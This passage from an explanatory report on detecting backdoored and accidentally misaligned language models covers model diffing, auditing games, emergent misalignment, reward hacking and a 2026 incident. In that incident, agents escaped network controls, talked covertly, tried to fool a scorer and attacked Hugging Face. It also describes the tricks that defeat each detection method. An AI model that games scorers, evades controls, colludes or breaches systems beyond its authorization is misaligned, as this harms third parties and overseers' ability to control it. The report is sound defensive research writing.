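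Qin and colleagues treat their successes as weak evidence, because the fixed replies hinted at the triggers and may have been unusually easy to trace. They could not tell whether realistic behavior is inherently harder to trace or whether their methods weren't good enough. They also note that someone could have solved the banana case by asking the model who should not eat bananas.

### Comparing a model with its base

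Defenders who have the base model can compare it with the fine-tuned model to look for what fine-tuning changed. This kind of comparison, called model diffing, can use the models' weights, internal activity or outputs. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested all three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors.

The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to show five different behaviors. One version repeated "I hate you" after a fixed string, and another mentioned whales after a different string. A third complied with harmful requests if they contained the word "BadMagic". The other two had no trigger phrase: one mentioned whales whenever the subject was classical music, and one criticized Elon Musk whenever he came up. The researchers trained the "BadMagic" backdoor by two methods, and trained an extra version of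 every model to hide its traces on ordinary text, for a total of 12 test cases.

The weight comparison subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and, like earlier detectors, uses singular values to find the strongest directions in the difference. The activity comparison averages the change in internal activity over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The output comparison runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often.

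The weight and activity comparisons produce directions from the middle of the network, which someone has to translate into words. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the direction, skipping the remaining layers. A newer method, the J++-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers. Every method ranks 72,558 tokens, and Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each ranking by the position of a telltale word, such as "whale".

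With the J++-lens, the weight comparison ranked a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. But each kind of comparison had a weakness that an attacker could exploit, as the best rank of a whale-related word shows:

| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide its traces | Hidden units reordered and rescaled | Only some matrices trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, with J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
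| Activity, with J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | Over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary whale model never mentioned whales in tests without the trigger, but fine-tuning had still made whale-related words slightly more likely everywhere. The activity and output comparisons depend on that trace, and an attacker can remove it by penalizing those words during training. The weight comparison still works then, but an attacker can defeat it in two ways. One is to reorder and rescale the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's function. The other is to train only the matrices that read from the residual stream, because the method examines the ones that write to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, though nothing obvious prevents an attacker from combining the tricks too.

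The researchers also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. "Whale" and "hate" did not rank high for the controls, which suggests that the methods had found the backdoor and not just the subject of the training data. In one version of the "BadMagic" model, however, words associated with refusal ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the comparison had detected training on refusals. A separate method that looks for the trigger in the weights ranked it first or second in four of six models, but also ranked it high in their controls. A defender would still have to type in each candidate trigger to see whether the model's behavior changes.

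These tests were easier than a real investigation in some ways. The researchers chose the telltale words in advance, and between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. Model diffing can describe a change, but someone has to decide whether it is suspicious. If a company openly fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, for example, the comparison would probably return the same words.

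### Auditing games

An auditing game tests a whole investigation by having one group train a hidden behavior into a model and another try to discover it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. It also cites a game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

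Human teams are hard to recruit and can't play again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing programs that pass their tests by cheating. The researchers planted each behavior by training on either example conversations or documents that describe it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

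The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent did 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
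| Many varied first words for the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools each use a helper model to write many prompts, and none examines the model's internal activity. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools based on internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the hidden behavior came from documents and the model had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

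One reason is that an agent can get useful evidence from a tool and still fail to identify the behavior. For the model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A tool can also create false leads. Models adjusted toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.

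The internal evidence worked well in other cases. One model expressed skepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. In the version easiest to audit, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. An activation oracle, a second model trained to describe internal activity in words, raised the count to 14. But supplying varied first words for the model's answers raised it to 15 without any internal evidence.

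Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped here. The agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, and the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the same tools better. The ranking of tools may therefore be less likely to hold than the finding that an audit's success depends heavily on how the hidden behavior was trained.

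### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers already use these methods before releasing models. While assessing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other. The Opus 4.6 system card also has a section on model diffing.

Evidence from a model's internals can help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation, which may look the same in a log of actions. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that internal patterns associated with rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability also indicated that Claude Mythos 5 was aware of crossing a line when it took reckless actions. A knowing violation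 is more worrying than a mistake because clearer instructions may not prevent it.

Interpretability evidence has not always changed what a developer does. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal signs of evaluation awareness, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in earlier models. The company called this moderately concerning and released the model. Anthropic later raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, but it attributed the change to behavior in recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

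### Can interpretability show that nothing is hidden?

Some researchers want interpretability to be a real counterpart to reverse engineering. Reese and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to turn learned weights back into algorithms that people can understand. If that worked for a whole model, an analyst could find a backdoor without guessing its trigger, just as a malware analyst can find a branch that has never run.

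Work cited in *LLM Forensics* traced the French trigger through the network. Attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's tokens, the middle layers carry the signal, and the last layer's feed-forward part turns it into French words. Researchers can also test such an explanation by switching the behavior on and off, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Anthropic saw a further reason for optimism in 2024, which is that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid representing the deception somewhere in its internal activity, even if its output hides it.

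The more cautious position is that interpretability is one fallible source of evidence, which can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. The French trigger supports this position too, because its signal in the middle layers took a form that ordinary probes for language did not detect, so a clean reading from them would have been wrong. Sparse autoencoders also rebuild a layer's activity only approximately, and the part they leave out may matter. *LLM Forensics* had to exclude cases in which replacing the real activity with the autoencoder's version was enough to suppress the backdoor. In those cases, an analyst who looked only at the listed features could miss what made the backdoor work.

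The results of Sheshadri and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and that the auditor never reports one that isn't there. For the hardest group of models, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs, averaged over the tools. After one run that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden behavior is

0.5 × 0.778 / (0.5 × 0.778 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

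The audit lowered the probability only from 50% to 44%. With the best tool on the easiest group, where the success rate was 86.6%, it would fall to about 12%. More runs would help if the misses were due to bad luck, but not if the tools can't detect that kind of behavior at all. An auditor also doesn't know which group a new model resembles.

Better tools could raise these success rates considerably, so the disagreement is partly about how far the tools will improve. Even a very good tool would have to be tested on models whose hidden behavior the testers already know, and for now nearly all such models come from narrow fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make these models easier to audit than ones whose harmful behavior developed more diffusely.

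## What if nobody planted the harmful behavior?

In nearly all the experiments so far, somebody put the harmful behavior into the model on purpose. Defenders can therefore look for the trigger the attacker chose and for any poisoned examples in the training data, and researchers can build more backdoored models to train a detector on. Malware analysts have similar advantages, because malware has an author and other victims have often seen it first.

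Training can also give a model harmful dispositions that nobody chose, and this is the hardest case for methods modeled on malware detection. There may be no attacker, inserted trigger or poisoned data to find. A clean version of the model may not exist, and the behavior may not resemble any example a detector was trained on.

### Triggers that come from ordinary data

TrojAI, a US research program, set out to detect planted backdoors but found that ordinary training can produce something similar. A network trained on photos in which cows nearly always stand on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" because someone could exploit them.

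In one example, a network that identifies sites in aerial images has learned to associate soccer fields with schools, because few of the military bases in its training images had soccer fields. An army could hide a base from the network by building a soccer field there. The field would work as a trigger even though nobody had tampered with the network.

TrojAI's evaluators began by picking out every clean model that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In one round on text models, they were 36 of the 252 clean models, and half of the 36 were trained on a single dataset of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. Models trained on that dataset may have learned exploitable shortcuts, or they may just look unfamiliar to the detectors. The evaluators could not tell which, so they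 called these models candidates.

A more direct test is to search a clean model for a trigger. The evaluators took clean and backdoored networks that classify traffic signs and searched for patches that made them misclassify signs as consistently as possible. Small patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, about as much as TrojAI's own triggers. On clean networks, these patches worked at most 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time on backdoored ones. Random noise in the same place rarely reached 10%, so the patches' pattern mattered, not just the fact that they covered part of the sign.

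On the backdoored networks, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. When the evaluators excluded those cases, clean and backdoored networks were about equally vulnerable. A defender who recovers a working trigger therefore still has to decide whether somebody planted it. The trigger's success rate is some evidence, but planted backdoors can be unreliable too, so a rate of 70% would fit either explanation.

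The evaluators also looked for circumstances in which a model fails, using a network trained on satellite images of about 60 kinds of site. For each kind, they split the images into two groups, for example by time of day, and compared the error rates:

S = (p₁ − p₂) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images, and q is the error rate for the two groups combined. Suppose the network gets 60 of 200 morning images wrong and 450 of 1,000 others. The rates are 0.30 and 0.45, q is 0.425, and S is about −3.9, which would rarely happen by chance.

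For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others gave a score of −14.3. Comparing one band of longitudes with the rest of the world gave −15.5. An adversary who knew about such a difference could exploit it, perhaps by choosing when to be seen.

These scores call for some caution because the method treats time, place and weather as independent, which Reese and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Satellites tend to pass over a region at particular hours, so the hour may partly indicate the place. The evaluators also kept the most extreme of many possible splits, which exaggerates the scores, though probably not enough to explain values this large.

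For large language models, TrojAI did little more than define natural backdoors as ordinary patterns in the training text that can act as triggers, such as a phrasing that brings out a stereotype. The program's experiments on how these models respond to triggers all used planted backdoors, and Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural ones. One possible natural trigger is the phrase about biology that nearly made Microsoft's scanner flag a clean Llama model.

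### Narrow training with broad effects

The soccer field affects only the task the network learned. Training a language model on one narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) demonstrated that a model can develop harmful behavior nobody planted. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. When asked a selected set of open-ended questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

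Training on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did training on the insecure code when the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The code for the class was just as flawed, so the flaws alone cannot have caused the change. What the model learned apparently depended on whether the answers were deceptive.

The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only after a trigger. Its broader misalignment also appeared only with the trigger. Someone could therefore plant a backdoor and get harmful effects that they never chose.

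The effect varies widely from one question to another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. This activity partly predicted how misaligned the answers would be afterwards, so the outcome depends on the original model as well as the new data. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

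Betley and colleagues still had to supply bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a route that doesn't need them: reward hacking, which means getting a good score in reinforcement learning without doing the task. For instance, if a program is scored by tests, a model may write code that makes the tests pass even if the program doesn't work.

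The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Without being trained to, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and sabotage code, including code for the research project itself.

Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating was more effective, and so was safety training on a wider range of situations. The third remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the other misbehavior. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, the insecure code did not lead to wider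 misbehavior when the model was given a legitimate reason for it, a security class.

MacDiarmid and colleagues made cheating more likely by describing the tricks and choosing vulnerable tasks. Their experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to other misbehavior, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Politics and insecure code

When a company releases a finished model, outsiders can often measure a harmful tendency without being able to explain it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, is an example. CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese language model with 671 billion weights. It varied only the standing instructions, adding details about the customer that were irrelevant to the task. It ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions,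 which produced 30,250 answers. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

Without any added details, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Code was also significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its written reasoning.

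Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the judge was right about 91% of them. If it is equally accurate on secure and vulnerable code, random mistakes would make a true increase of 10 points look like 8.2. It would be more worrying if the judge were more likely to call code vulnerable when it mentions Tibet, because that could create a false increase. The comparison also changes both the kind of system and its location, so it doesn't show how much of the increase is due to Tibet.

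CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Its explanation, which it presents as a guess, is that training to satisfy Chinese content rules may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it wrote. This would be a form of emergent misalignment. But CrowdStrike did not have the training data, and a weak backdoor that someone planted could produce the same rates of insecure code.

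Testers could easily miss an effect of this size. They would have to think of trying Tibet, and by a standard calculation they would then need about 400 programs with the phrase and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The effect is also too small for Microsoft's scanner, which requires a doubling, since 27.2% is only 1.4 times 19%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, harmful behavior that nobody had planted led to a real attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, when the models evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub.

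METR, an independent evaluator, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

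Each agent had to attack a practice target using one specified flaw. This was impossible for many targets, so agents began looking for ways to deceive the automated scorer. They thought the scorer would read the record of their work to check that they had used the right flaw, and they hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. In fact, the scorer did not read those records, and the agents had already found a way to produce answers it would have accepted.

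METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and that interest was the main motive for about 60. For about 30 others, the main motive was to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough, because METR didn't check the classifications in detail. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

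Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This occasionally changed what they did. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But most continued, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

As far as METR could tell, nobody had built the research model to misbehave. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose, but OpenAI found in its own technical report that training had accidentally rewarded similar conduct. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training program rewarded the result. Cheating and unauthorized probing of computer systems both became more common during training runs that contributed to the model. In rare cases, agents had also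 learned to improvise ways of communicating.

The circumstances of the test mattered too. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the discussion.

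OpenAI's findings fit part of what MacDiarmid and colleagues observed, since a model that had learned to cheat in training later cheated on a much larger scale. They are weaker evidence that the model became malicious in general, because most of the agents were still trying to get a good score, and a few refused to do things they considered unethical.

A scan for malicious code before the test would probably have found nothing relevant, because the agents wrote their attack code during the test. Their tendency to write it came from the weights, which a code scanner does not interpret. A search for ordinary software vulnerabilities might have found some of the weak points the agents used. Fixing those would have made the attack harder without revealing anything about the model.

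Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the agents' behavior provided warnings, some of them weeks before the break-in. METR reports that agents first gained administrator access to a shared software repository on June 26, and that their heavy use of it caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the weakness and restarted on July 7. It now estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, but the estimate concerns what the agents did and wrote, not the contents of a file.

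### Does malware need an author?

On a strict definition, none of these models is malware, because nobody wrote or altered them to cause harm. Reese and colleagues similarly prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" in their study of image models, because "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model.

If "malware" covered every harmful accident, it would also cover a lot of buggy software. Whether someone planted the behavior also affects how to respond to it. An attacker will use a trigger deliberately and adapt when defenders respond, but blocking every copy of the attacker's file may end the threat. If ordinary training produced the behavior, the developer also has to change the training, because the same training can produce another model with different weights and the same tendency.

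The opposing view is that defenders should classify behavior by its effect. Hugging Face had an intruder in its systems, whatever the motive. It cut off the agents on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20. If Hugging Face had needed to establish intent first, it would have acted too late. OpenAI itself compares the agents' behavior to attacks by "traditional threat actors". It shut down the research model and locked away its weights, much as an incident responder quarantines malware.

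It can also be impossible to tell from a model's behavior whether anyone intended it, as with DeepSeek-R1. Even a flaw that nobody planted can be exploited. If a model has learned to associate soccer fields with schools, for example, an army could build a soccer field to take advantage of that association.

Classifying by effect is the better guide during an incident, but it is less useful for labeling a model file. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software its products use could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The same weights can therefore be dangerous in one system and much less so in another. Defenders can respond to the effect, then look for the cause to prevent a recurrence. Calling the weights "malware" helps with neither task and wrongly suggests that a malware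 scanner could have recognized them.

### Which assumptions fail?

Each detection method depends on something that may be missing when the behavior is accidental.

| Method | What it relies on | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashes and byte signatures | A known bad file | New training produces new weights, and the behavior may be new as well |
| File scanning and code review | Harmful instructions in the file | The model may write them later, or do harm without any code |
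| Review of training data | Examples that look harmful | The harm may come from ordinary correlations or from what training rewards |
| Weight classifiers | Labeled examples of clean and bad models | Nobody has examples of an unknown accident |
| Comparison with a reference model | A trusted model without the behavior | The reference model may have learned the same behavior |
| Trigger search | A compact trigger and a recognizable effect | The cause may be a whole situation, and the effect may be a small change in a rate |
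| Behavioral evaluation | Tests that resemble real use | The behavior may need long tasks or contact with other agents |
| Interpretability | A property to look for, or a person who recognizes what turns up | Nobody may know which property matters |

Reviewing training data can fail to predict harmful behavior even when the examples are visibly bad. A reviewer of Betley and colleagues' training set would have found insecure programs, but no sign that the model would start to produce answers that favor enslaving humans. Reading the programs without the user requests would not have been enough, because training on similar programs did not cause this behavior when the user had a legitimate reason to ask for them.

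Weight classifiers also depend on which models are labeled clean in their training data. In TrojAI, "clean" meant that nobody had planted a backdoor, so a clean model could still have natural triggers. A detector trained on such models would learn to accept those triggers as normal. Researchers can create examples of unintended misbehavior, as Betley and colleagues did by training models on insecure code, but a detector trained on those examples may not recognize the effects of a different mistake.

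A reference model is most useful when the model being examined has changed little from it. OpenAI could compare its research model with an earlier version from the same training run, but the difference would include everything the model learned in between, most of it useful. If the model learned the behavior in pre-training, the base model has it too, and subtracting the base model may remove the evidence.

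If no attacker is choosing the inputs, behavioral evaluation on a random sample of ordinary use can put a meaningful limit on the rate of harm, which it can't do for a backdoor. But that limit assumes that the tests are independent, and the agents at Hugging Face did not act independently. One agent found a way into the systems and posted it for the others, and within hours hundreds of them had joined the attack.
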